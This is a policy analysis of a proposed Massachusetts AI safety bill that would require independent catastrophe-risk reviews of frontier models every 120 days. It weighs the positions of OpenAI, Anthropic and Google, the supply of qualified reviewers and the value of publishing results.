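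Under the Massachusetts proposal described in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), outside organisations would assess at least once every 120 days whether a developer's frontier models could cause a catastrophe. The company's own guidelines would not bind them. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. A separate yearly audit would check compliance, as in Illinois.

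Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers a uniform standard based on the Illinois law. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposed the Senate's language.

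OpenAI did endorse a weaker Massachusetts bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that this bill lacks the independent tests, the public reports on them, and the Attorney General's power to seek penalties. Axios says Anthropic's preferred version requires testing every six months, not every 120 days, so Axios may be describing a different draft.

Fowler's comparison is fair about the amount of work, but a car inspection that checked only whether owners followed their own maintenance plans would find few faulty brakes. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. That depends on whether a company must wait for a review before releasing a model. The reviews would happen every 120 days, whatever the company's release schedule, and the state couldn't use a bad result to stop development, so the delay would come mostly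 from the staff time and computing power that the reviewers need.

The stronger objection is that there may not be enough good reviewers. Five developers would need at least 15 reviews a year between them. METR and Redwood struggled to get through the transcripts of a single incident at Hugging Face. A rushed review by a firm the developer hired might reassure the public more than it should. Anthropic, which already has six METR researchers working inside the company, would also find the requirement easier to meet than most of its rivals.

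A longer interval might solve this, as might requiring a full review only when a company releases a substantially more capable model. Publishing the results is the more valuable half of the proposal. In its California transparency report, a company need only state how involved outside evaluators were, so it can disclose that it hired one and leave out most of what the evaluator thought.

In August the Massachusetts House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the Senate's provisions. Lawmakers no longer have to finish such negotiations by July 31 (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). On October 2 Senator Barry Finegold, who led the bill through the chamber, was still arguing for state safeguards, although he thinks AI regulation should be a federal priority (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).
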